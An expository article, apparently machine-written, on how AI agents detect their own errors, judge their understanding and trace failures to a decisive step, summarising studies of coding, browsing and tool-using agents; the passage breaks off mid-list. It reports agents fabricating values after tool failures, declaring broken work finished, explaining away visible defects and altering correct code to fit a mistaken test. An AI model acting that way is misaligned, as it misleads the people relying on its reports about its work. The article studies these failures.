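# How AI systems analyse their own failures and judge the depth of their own understanding

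## What self-examination by an AI system involves

Self-examination by an AI system means checking its own work, looking for the cause when the work has gone wrong, and judging how far it can rely on its knowledge of a subject. The human counterpart is metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Self-examination has become a practical concern in AI because companies now run language models as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal, often with nobody reading each step. When an agent goes wrong halfway through, there may be no one else to notice.

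In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks a coding agent to add refunds to its billing program. The agent reads the existing code, writes a refund function and six tests for it, and reports that the job is done when all six pass. Some weeks later the accounts do not balance, because a customer who had paid in a foreign currency received a refund at the current exchange rate instead of the rate from the day of purchase, which the company's books require. The agent had written the tests from the same incomplete understanding of refunds as the function, so none of them involved a foreign currency.

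One can ask which step introduced the fault here and what would repair it. A separate question is whether the agent understood refunds well enough to take on the job or to declare it finished. Once someone shows it the wrong refund, the agent may quickly find the faulty line and fix it properly without understanding how refunds interact with sales tax or partial returns. An agent that knows bookkeeping thoroughly can also type the wrong variable name. Both a string of good repairs and a single error are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent understands its task.

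### Monitoring and control

John Flavell set out metacognition as a field of study in 1979, and in 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed the two-level model of thinking that much later work follows. The object level does the task, such as remembering, calculating or writing. The meta level holds a simplified model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level about how the work is going or how likely an answer is to be right. Control is the flow of instructions down to the object level to carry on, spend longer, switch method or stop.

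*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, applies this division to machines. In the framework, monitoring covers noticing errors, estimating the chance that an answer is correct, tracking one's progress in learning, and judging where a piece of information came from. Control covers correcting errors and choosing how to learn. The framework adds metacognitive knowledge, which is what a system knows about its own abilities, limits and habits. For example, an agent that had a history of forgetting about currencies, and some access to that history, would have had a reason to write a seventh test.

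Monitoring passes up a signal that contains less information than the thinking it summarises. In people, this signal consists of feelings of knowing, judgements of learning and confidence, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale and the University of California, Irvine. A feeling of confidence does not show what produced it, but control still has to act on it. Because control itself returns no information, Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as a logically separate process.

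Monitoring and control can each fail while the other works. Liu and colleagues describe weak students who overrate their abilities and prepare too little. Their control is sound, since stopping early is sensible for anyone who knows the material, but it relies on faulty monitoring. Language models show something like the reverse when a final answer contradicts the reasoning the model has just written, which is one of the failures the survey collects. If the reasoning was right, the model had the information but did not use it in its answer. Other cases are harder to classify. An agent that runs the same failing command nine times may have no signal that the command is failing, or it may have the signal but nothing else to try. A better error detector would help only in the first case.

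### Four kinds of shortfall

Monitoring has to detect slips, false beliefs, gaps in knowledge, and methods that work but work poorly, not all of which are errors in the usual sense. A check that catches one of these can be useless for detecting another.

A slip is a failure of execution. For example, the billing agent has the right exchange rate but types the wrong variable name. Rereading the code has a fair chance of exposing the mistake, because the agent already knows enough to recognise it.

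Rereading helps much less when the agent has a false belief. ("Belief" here means only something that the agent's actions and reports rely on being true.) Suppose the agent assumes the payment provider's amounts are in dollars when they are in cents. Every line of the code agrees with that belief, and any self-test (a check the agent writes or chooses for its own work) probably will too. The agent needs outside evidence, such as a real transaction, to contradict it.

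When an agent lacks knowledge, there may be no contradiction to reveal the gap. If it has never encountered the rule about purchase-day rates, the rule's absence creates no conflict in its stored knowledge. In practice, a gap is hard to distinguish from a false belief, because a system that lacks a rule tends to fill in a default. The finished code shows which rate the agent used, but not whether it considered another.

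A method can also produce correct results but be poor in other ways. For example, a refund function that searches the company's whole order history for every refund will pass every test of correctness. The agent can find fault with the function only if it applies another standard, such as time or cost.

### How a language model answers, and how an agent is built on it

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps,

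p(x₁, …, xₙ | question) = p(x₁ | question) × p(x₂ | question, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | question, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and it describes how expected the wording is. A true statement in unusual words can score below a false one in familiar words, so the number is not a ready-made measure of confidence in the claim.

An AI model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, first by having the model predict very large amounts of text and later by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. Answering a question normally doesn't change the weights. If a model detects a mistake during a task, the discovery lasts only as long as it stays in the text the model can read or in notes that other software keeps.

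Many current models write a reasoning trace, sometimes a long one, before they answer. In it, the model works through the problem, tries options and may stop to check a step. The model produces the tokens in the trace the same way it produces any others. The trace can help because every later token depends on what is already written, so a line such as "this total looks too high" can change everything after it. The trace is an output of the computation, not a log of it, and the model may compute things that never appear there.

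*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that controls how and when the model runs. The harness assembles the model's input, calls tools, tracks the state of the task, and loops through reasoning, acting and observing. In the billing case, the model writes a request to run the tests, the harness runs them and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there.

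Monitoring can happen inside the model's computation, in the trace, or in the harness. A harness that rejects the word "done" until the company's own tests pass is monitoring the work without the model's involvement. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They concede that a model then seems more or less intelligent depending on the harness around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. This drawback is fairly serious for self-examination, because if a test that somebody else wrote caught the error, it is not obvious that the agent examined itself at all.

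### HACKER and the metacognitive loop

Programs that debug their own plans are about half a century older than today's agents. Gerald Sussman's HACKER wrote and repaired small programs for stacking toy blocks with a hand that could lift one block at a time. In an example from *Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973), the task is to put block A on block B while a third block, C, sits on A. HACKER starts with one short program that calls a built-in operation, and a comment stating what that operation needs. The operation puts one block on another if nothing stands on the first and the second has room, and otherwise returns an error message.

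The operation fails with an error message showing the unmet requirement, that C must not be on A. HACKER traces back to the comment, finds that the needs stated there are not met, and patches in code that clears A and makes room on B before the move. The patch also marks each of these conditions as protected, to catch bugs in which one subgoal interferes with another. HACKER has no procedure for clearing a block, so it writes one from its definition of a clear block (one with nothing on it) and some coding tricks that apply in any domain. The new procedure finds another place for each thing on the block. In this case it moves C to the table, but it can also handle larger piles.

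The same report describes a plan that works poorly. HACKER sets A down in the middle of C, then has to push A into a corner to make room for B. Sussman reasons that if an object moves twice with nothing else happening in between, the first move should have put it in the right place. HACKER lets the plan finish, looks up the two moves in its history and rewrites the first one. Sussman adds that this debugging knowledge was not yet coded, so the example is a design rather than a result. His thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), describes a program whose performance improves with practice. The program keeps its procedures in an "Answer Library", indexed by type of problem, and can generalise a new procedure and add it to the library.

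Goldstein and Sussman (1974) argued in *Some Projects in Automatic Programming* that a system that plans without every detail, generalises and simplifies will inevitably produce bugs, but cannot do without those techniques. Unless it can debug, it has to be right the first time. They also wrote that HACKER's concepts needed much more development to be of practical use. The blocks world certainly made debugging easier for HACKER. As soon as an action failed, an error message named the unmet condition, and HACKER's reasons were recorded beside its code as comments that it could test one by one. The billing program, by contrast, raised no error and had no comment recording an assumption about exchange rates.

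Three decades later, Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, addressed failures that produce no error message. Their concern was brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail completely when circumstances drift slightly outside its specification. Their remedy is the metacognitive loop, in which the system notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response. An anomaly is a deviation from expected values or outcomes, so a system without expectations cannot note one. Their example is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a robot race, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. An expectation of forward progress would have been enough to reveal the problem, even with the fence undetected. They also mention a satellite that turned away from Earth on command, had no instruction to turn back, and could receive no further commands.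 A general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have saved it.

Noting an anomaly is useful even when assessment fails, because a system that detects a problem but cannot identify it can still ask for help, try things at random or move on to another task. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition*, another paper on the loop, also includes ignoring the anomaly as a reasonable response, once the system has considered whether it matters.

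Anderson and Perlis built the loop on a formalism they call active logic, in which each inference takes one step of time and the system can refer to its beliefs at earlier steps. If its store of beliefs contains both P and ¬P at step i, a rule adds the statement Contra(i, P, ¬P) at step i + 1, and the system can avoid using either belief until it has resolved the conflict. The rule catches only contradictions that are explicit in the store. Anderson and Perlis accept this limit because no procedure can decide in general whether a sufficiently rich set of beliefs is consistent. The system can easily find out what it does not know by searching the store for the relevant formula. A language model's knowledge, however, is spread across its weights, so somebody has to run the model and interpret what happens to learn whether it knows something.

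The evidence for the loop is modest. *The Metacognitive Loop* reports several pilot studies in which systems with such a component coped better, but the designers ran these studies themselves. The idea also did not spread quickly. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, still found reflection "utterly missing" from mainstream AI. They sketched an architecture with a separate reflective layer above the part that acts. The simplest version of this layer predicts the consequences of a proposed action and can block it. Fuller versions also learn new models of the system itself and recast them in other forms.

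That verdict is from early 2023 and is now dated. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models now often show reflective behaviour, and that this behaviour is associated with higher accuracy. It is less clear whether this is what Lewis and Sarkadi were asking for. Their layer is separate from the part it checks, whereas in a reasoning trace one model writes both the work and the check.

### A loosely used word

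The word metacognition became common in work on language models from about 2023, but Liu and colleagues found no clear definition of it in their survey. Much of the literature uses it for simple reflection and revision, in which a model answers, rereads its answer, perhaps with some feedback, and answers again. Liu and colleagues object that this often matches the psychological concept only loosely.

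The more careful definitions diverge as well. One in the survey's list is the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations. Another, "metacognitive confidence", is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A model with a strong internal signal that it knows something false would have high metacognitive confidence but judge its own competence poorly. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes a capacity to keep performing as well as changing constraints allow, which refers to behaviour and assumes nothing about mental states.

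Liu and colleagues include all these usages in their survey and note the differences. That is reasonable for a survey, but it leaves readers to work out which sense applies to each result. This loose usage probably explains part of the disagreement the survey records between studies that find reflective behaviour reminiscent of metacognition and studies that find models far from giving useful confidence judgements, since a model could easily do one and fail at the other. Revision on request is evidence only of control. Showing that it depends on monitoring would require evidence that the model revises its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

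## Noticing that something has gone wrong

An agent notices an error when it compares what happened with what it expected and finds a difference. Anderson and Perlis's driverless vehicle couldn't make this comparison because it had no expectation. An agent that has one can still miss an error if the expectation is wrong, if the agent fails to check it, or if the agent sees the mismatch and decides that it doesn't matter.

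The billing agent could have taken its expectations from several places. The company's specification might give the exchange rate to use. An error message from a tool is the crudest signal, since everyone expects a working tool not to return one. A self-test might check that refunding a $40 purchase returns $40. An independent reference is something the agent did not make and has good reason to trust, such as refunds the company's accountants worked out by hand last year. The agent can also redo the job from scratch and see whether the results agree. These options take different amounts of effort, but how likely each one is to contain the same mistake as the work matters more.

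A detector must also avoid flagging correct work. An agent that flagged everything would catch every error but be useless, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate.

### Loud and quiet tool failures

Tool failures are convenient for studying detection because experimenters can plant them and know when they happened. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform, and broke one tool call in each run. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning that the agent received an error message when the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter. In the fourth, quiet kind, the call succeeded but returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

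Agents treated the loud failures as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the quiet ones in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the quiet detections were probably general suspicion that happened to be right. Timeouts and corrupted values occurred at the same median step, so timing doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that an error message needs no interpretation, whereas an agent can notice a wrong value only if it has some expectation of what the value should be. For example, it has to know that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank does, and has to think of this while doing something else.

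Models that write a reasoning trace noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than sibling models without one, although they changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of one pair of models, asking them to check after each call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 59.6% of quiet failures with the line and 60.6% without it. The line may not have helped because it gave the models nothing new to compare the result with. The models in the study are small or fairly old by late 2026, and Kraishan counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it.

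Other work on tool failures also finds that the signal matters. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made something up after 10% to 25% of tool failures, with the exact share varying by prompt. They either stated a value that the tool had never returned or gave a false excuse for not stating one. How often they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response made the failure explicit. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. These runs went wrong when the agent first received the faulty data and accepted it without detecting a problem, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal.

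### Errors in the agent's own earlier work

An agent's own mistakes often produce no error message. The billing program, for example, ran for weeks without one. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents notice such mistakes in work they have already finished. It used 73 features from the histories of real software projects, each divided into 2 to 10 stages that follow the order in which developers had extended it. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds a command that starts a run and waits for it to complete, and the third allows file input. A fault in the first command carries over into the second.

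Ten agents worked through the stages, each in one continuous session and on its own code. After every stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and of the behaviour that should have stayed the same. They didn't tell the agent the result or undo failed work. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of whole features. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features.

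New behaviour worked in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and in 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Difficult tasks would produce some gap anyway, because they cause several failures in a row, but the gap was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). They also traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to a defect left over from an earlier stage.

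In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and the rate was at least 90% for every agent. There is also little sign that agents noticed errors without reporting them. The nine agents that ran in the same harness made only 4–18% more tool calls after a failed stage than after a passed one, and the share used for testing hardly changed.

Agents noticed the earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly at detecting errors. This is plausible, but the errors that agents noticed may also have been the easiest to fix, so they might not repair two thirds of the rest even if they noticed them.

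Three language models read the transcripts and decided by majority vote whether an agent had noticed an error. One of the researchers checked 60 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 56. The disagreement rate, 4 in 60, is slightly higher than the share of errors noticed, so the 94.9% figure is less exact than it looks. But the labels would have to be far less accurate to overturn the finding.

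The study also has a conflict of interest. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and Hunyuan 4 Preview, an unreleased Tencent model, was both one of the ten agents and one of the three judges. It had the lowest rate of unnoticed errors, 90.2%, but I would not put much weight on that ranking. The conflict less easily explains the overall result, because every agent did badly, including Tencent's.

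*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a benchmark from Amazon (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests taken from 140 Python projects. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code, and agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed. The agents began each request in a fresh conversation with no memory of their earlier work, whereas Tencent's test kept the whole session going. Errors persisted in both tests, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause.

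### What a passing self-test is worth

Most agents stop once their own tests pass. In Wang and colleagues' data, 73.8% of stages ended on a passing self-test, and the new behaviour was correct in 52.7% of those. It was correct in 50.4% of all stages. One can see how little the self-test adds by imagining 1,000 stages at these rates:

| | Correct | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended on a passing self-test | 389 | 349 | 738 |
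| Ended any other way | 115 | 147 | 262 |
| Total | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

The last self-test passed in 389 of the 504 correct stages, or 77%, and in 349 of the 496 faulty ones, or 70%. The ratio of these two rates measures the strength of the evidence:

P(pass | correct) / P(pass | faulty) = 0.77 / 0.70 ≈ 1.1

By Bayes' rule, a passing test multiplies the odds that the work is correct by this ratio. Here the odds go from 504:496 to 389:349, which raises the probability from 50.4% to 52.7%. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the result carried no information. If the tests had passed on only 7% of faulty stages, the ratio would have been 11, and a passing test would have raised the probability from about 50% to about 92%.

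After a failed stage, 24.5% of passing self-tests accompanied correct work, while 22.6% of all such stages were correct. Wang and colleagues describe the self-test as least reliable at this point, but the ratio between the two figures is still about 1.1. The tests were uninformative all along, and a smaller share of passes accompanied correct work because less of the work was correct. An agent that always stops when its tests pass is therefore most likely to accept incorrect work just after an error it has missed.

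A failing self-test was not much better evidence. In the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the new behaviour was correct 45.2% of the time, which makes a failing test about 1.2 times as likely on faulty work as on correct work. In 321 of these stages (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or predated them, which is not absurd given how poor the tests were.

An agent can easily check whether a failure predates its latest changes by running the same test on the code as it stood when the stage began. If the test fails there too, the new changes did not cause the failure. Agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). The check rules out only changes from the current stage, because the code at the start of a later stage already includes the agent's earlier work, which may have caused the failure.

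Covering more of the specification helped somewhat. The judges found that the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages were correct. Where the checks exercised only some of the criteria, 42.1% were correct. Many faulty stages therefore had tests that covered the right behaviour but were written with the wrong expected results.

### Stopping early

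*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) studies when an agent decides that it has finished. Its benchmark has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a large request with a budget of two to four hours. One task is to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then update it to version 5.5. Nine models attempted each task four times, building on their own earlier code at each step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing every step in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model.

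Agents seldom failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time budget and left more than an hour unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were exceptions, using up the budget in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. When a model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions were about the same length. The agents seem to have stopped because they judged, often wrongly, that the work was complete.

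The final reports are consistent with this. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named a specific problem but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent gave the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of failed steps, and it left no final report in 19%. Agents that named a problem had noticed it, so they lacked either the ability to fix it or a reason to keep trying.

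Agents also reported unqualified success in 73% of the steps they passed. A clean report was thus about 1.4 times as likely on a passed step as on a failed one, and Zeng and colleagues found that 57% of steps with a clean report had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps with a clean report that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
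| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

By the same calculation, Opus 5.5 was a little over twice as likely to give a clean report on work that passed as on work that failed. The two Claude models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. The Claude models still tended to stop before their time ran out.

Claude Opus 5.5, the model that looks best on this measure, also classified the 2,157 sampled reports. I doubt that this conflict of interest matters much, because it did not know which model had written a report or whether the step had passed, and a second, independent labelling of 209 of the steps agreed in 94.5% of comparisons. The researchers all work at Klavis AI, a commercial firm, but they have released the tasks for others to run.

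The definition of failure is a more serious complication, because a step fails if it misses any check. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make existing code faster, and 88.2% of the failures among those were correct programs that were no faster than the benchmark's own solution. Reporting such a step as complete is a milder mistake than handing over a broken feature, and a correctness test could not have shown that the program was too slow.

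In many failures, the agent saw evidence of a defect and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program output NaN ("not a number") where the documentation required 0, but accepted this because the code inherited from the previous release did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left. In a task to modernise an old Python program, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many failures were of this kind, but their examples show that an agent can have a correct expectation, compare the result with it and still not act on the discrepancy.

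### When the work and its check share a mistake

Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* why an agent's tests so often agree with faulty work. The agent writes both its program and its tests from its own interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation differs from the specification, the program can pass every test even though both the program and the tests violate the specification. The tests then measure whether the agent followed its own interpretation, and it usually did. In the billing case, the agent's interpretation lacked the rule about purchase-day exchange rates.

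A coding agent's own tests often miss its mistakes. Most of the failed programs from *TDD-Agent* (2026), a system that uses generated tests to refine its code, passed those tests but failed the project's own. In 228 of the failed stages that Wang and colleagues examined, something the agent had done prevented the hidden tests from compiling, most often a missing or mismatched name or type. About three quarters of the missing names were in the specification for the current stage or an earlier one. An agent's own tests cannot catch this kind of mistake, because they call the function by whatever name the agent gave it.

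Wang and colleagues also sampled 60 stages in which the work was wrong even though the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed, and there was no earlier failure to inherit. For each stage, they identified the first expectation that the work violated. It was explicit in the specification in 34 stages, implicit there in 12, and followed from the existing code in the other 14, so the agents could have formed the right expectation every time. Rereading the specification may still not have been enough, since a reader who misunderstood a sentence once can easily do so again.

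A mistaken test can lead an agent to damage correct work. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. In a task to build a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test and then, to match it, reversed the order of arguments in a command for moving messages. The official standard, which was in its workspace, required the original order.

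Passing runs in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark differed from failing runs mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task to build TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a passing run by Claude Opus 5.5 built an established conformance suite from the packages available to it and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against OpenSSL, another implementation of TLS. OpenSSL is also an independent reference, so testing against an independent reference is not enough if it exercises too little of the behaviour.

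On another task, a passing run compiled the same programs in two versions of a debugging format and compared the results. This comparison exposes an error that a failing run left uncorrected. It can work even without knowing the right answer, as long as the two outputs should agree.

In a third case, two runs made the same unrequested upgrade to a software library, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One run compared the new behaviour with the original application, saw the difference and reversed the upgrade. The other run, by GPT-6 Astra, kept the upgrade and failed. These are selected cases, not a systematic comparison, but in each one the useful expectation came from outside the agent's interpretation of the task.

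Sion and April tested whether a separate checker could supply such expectations. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the first one's conversation or tests, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers used 46 planted faults to compare the two sets of tests. The builder's tests caught 85.1% on average and the second copy's caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, did no better than the builder, but a single pair of models is not enough to tell whether its origin or its ability was the reason.

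The experiment showed that a fresh context helped to fill gaps in the tests, but not whether it also corrects misreadings, because the builder made none. The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, but it had not tested some subtle behaviour that it had implemented properly, such as tying a payment identifier to the user instead of the login session.

The extra checking also produced false alarms. If the researchers had used the fresh copy's tests to decide what could be released, the tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. The number was still 8 after the researchers corrected for a defect in their own testing code.

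Another way to catch errors is to do the whole job more than once. In N-version programming, several parties write the same program independently, and any disagreement between the versions reveals an error. This works only if the versions fail in different places. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in a few items of the specification, across programming languages and agents. For example, many agents asked for the smallest circle enclosing some points instead computed the circle passing through them. When three points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest enclosing one. Comparing two versions that share this error won't reveal it, because they agree.

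Having a model review finished code takes fewer resources, but when Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time.

### A forged success message

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where agents routinely write tests. On a website, the nearest equivalent to a test is looking at the page again. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, an email service and a patient portal. They ran each of 519 tasks twice, once normally and once with changes that a competent user could detect and work around. They judged each run by the final state of the website's database, so a purchase counted only if it had gone through.

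In one group of changes, the website displayed a message that an action had succeeded when nothing had happened. This is the clearest kind of quiet failure, because the only explicit signal is false. Six agents that read the page as text failed 70% of the 504 runs of this type. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item. It submitted the return, received the false confirmation and said the task was finished at the fifth step, without opening the order to check its status. It completed the same task on the unaltered site.

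Across all the changes, 75% of these agents' classified failures were what Yin and colleagues call belief failures, in which the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. Four of the six agents declared 99–100% of their runs finished, so the declaration carried essentially no information about whether a run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but more than half of those had failed too.

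People coped with the changes much better than the agents did. The changes lowered human participants' first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points on a balanced subset of 140 tasks, while the six agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set. The difference was larger for changes that mainly require the user to check a result. People passed 85% of the tasks with those changes at the first attempt, and no agent passed more than 41%.

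These rates measure what agents do when a site misleads them, not how often real sites do so. The agents were also about a generation older than those in the coding studies. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the relevant page before declaring a task finished, but they did not test this. Kraishan's result gives some reason to doubt that it would help, since a general instruction to check each result changed nothing there. However, reopening the order page, unlike a general reminder, would give the agent a new fact to compare with its belief that the return had gone through.

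## Finding the step that caused a failure

After someone shows the billing agent a wrong refund, the agent still has to find the step in its work that caused the error. Researchers call this failure attribution. It relies on a record of what the agent did, including its messages, tool calls and their results. Finding some mistake in the record is often easy, because a failed run can contain many. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 295 mistakes or other failures to make progress in 44 failed runs of one system. Agents recover from some of these, and others never affect the result.

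To pick out the one that mattered, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error with a counterfactual. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and continue from there. If the altered run succeeds, step t was a decisive error. When several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

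t* = the smallest t such that the run failed, but succeeds once step t is corrected

The definition has to be counterfactual because a harmless mistake and a fatal one can look the same in the record of a run. They differ in what would have happened without them, which isn't in the record, so anyone working from the record alone has to estimate it.

Suppose the billing agent wrote its refund function at step 8 and its tests at step 11. Correcting step 8 would have made the books balance. If the tests had included a foreign-currency refund with the right expected amount, the agent would probably also have seen the function fail and fixed it. Both steps qualify, and the rule picks step 8.

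The definition does not specify who continues the task after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions change as needed "to ensure correctness". If every later action is correct, the earliest mistake nearly always qualifies, even if the agent had already recovered from it. If the same fallible agent continues, the test is stricter, but it no longer has a yes-or-no answer, because the agent might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

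### Three ways to read a record

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 runs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer questions that needed some research. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that browses the web and reads files. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the records and agreeing on which agent was responsible for each failure and which step was decisive. They were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels.

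Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole record and names the agent and the step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake. The third is a binary search, in which the judge decides which half of the record contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. Their accuracy was as follows when the judge did not know the right answer to the original question:

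| | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On the short records, all three procedures identified the step that caused the failure less often than a random choice would have. Giving the step-by-step judge the right answer to the task raised its accuracy on those records from 15.3% to 25.5%, but an agent in the middle of its work does not have that answer.

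Judges name the right agent more often than the right step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. Magentic-One has five agents, and each may act many times in a long record, so a judge that has found the right agent still has to choose among its turns. Some agents are also at fault more often than others. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leaves agent accuracy out of its tests because a judge can score well by always naming the agent most often at fault.

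The three procedures also miss the exact step in different ways. A judge that reads the whole record at once tends to get close to the error. On the long records, it came within five steps 43% of the time, but identified the exact step only about 4% of the time. The step-by-step judge is more exact, but has to decide before it has seen whether the mistake mattered. In a binary search, the judge can't recover after choosing the wrong half. A record of 32 steps requires five choices, and a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). On records of more than 90 steps, the accuracy of all three procedures was close to zero. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still lists attribution over long records as an open problem.

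Newer models do better even without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to find the step. Claude Opus 5 named it in 51% of short records and 36% of long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra did about equally well. Claude Opus 4.8 was best on the long records, with 39%. The percentages for long records are all multiples of 1/28, so the test set probably had 28 of them, and the best model got 11 right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's capability. That holds among the small models they tested, but those models named the step in at most 11% of the long records, well below any of the large ones.

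### Checking steps and tracing what depends on them

AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built, gives the judge a list of broken rules along with the record. It derives some rules in advance from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from any written policy, such as a shop's rules on returns. It derives others at each step from the task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step passes or fails. Ordinary code runs the test where possible, and a language model runs it where the rule needs interpretation. In one case, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that the number must match the tool's response, recounted the options and recorded the mismatch with the supporting evidence.

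AgentRx's list of broken rules helped GPT-5, acting as the judge, find the step that caused a failure. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 43% on customer-service tasks, but only from 33% to 36% on long Magentic-One records. The list can mislead the judge because a broken rule may be a consequence of the error instead of its source. In one record, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. AgentRx flagged step 51, where a safety filter blocked the run, and the judge identified the filter as the cause instead of the false assumption.

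*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by working out which steps depend on which. A language model links each tool request to its result and each value to the later steps that use it. The system then lists the steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. A final judge compares these candidates on whether a correct action was possible at that step and whether it would have led to success.

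One of Deng and colleagues' examples is a question about how many films two rankings have in common. A browsing agent retrieves a table at step 12, an assistant uses it to compare the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five. The right answer is six. DeFA connects the steps as 12 → 16 → 19, and one can work backwards along the chain:

- Step 19 passes on the count that it received, so the error came from further back.
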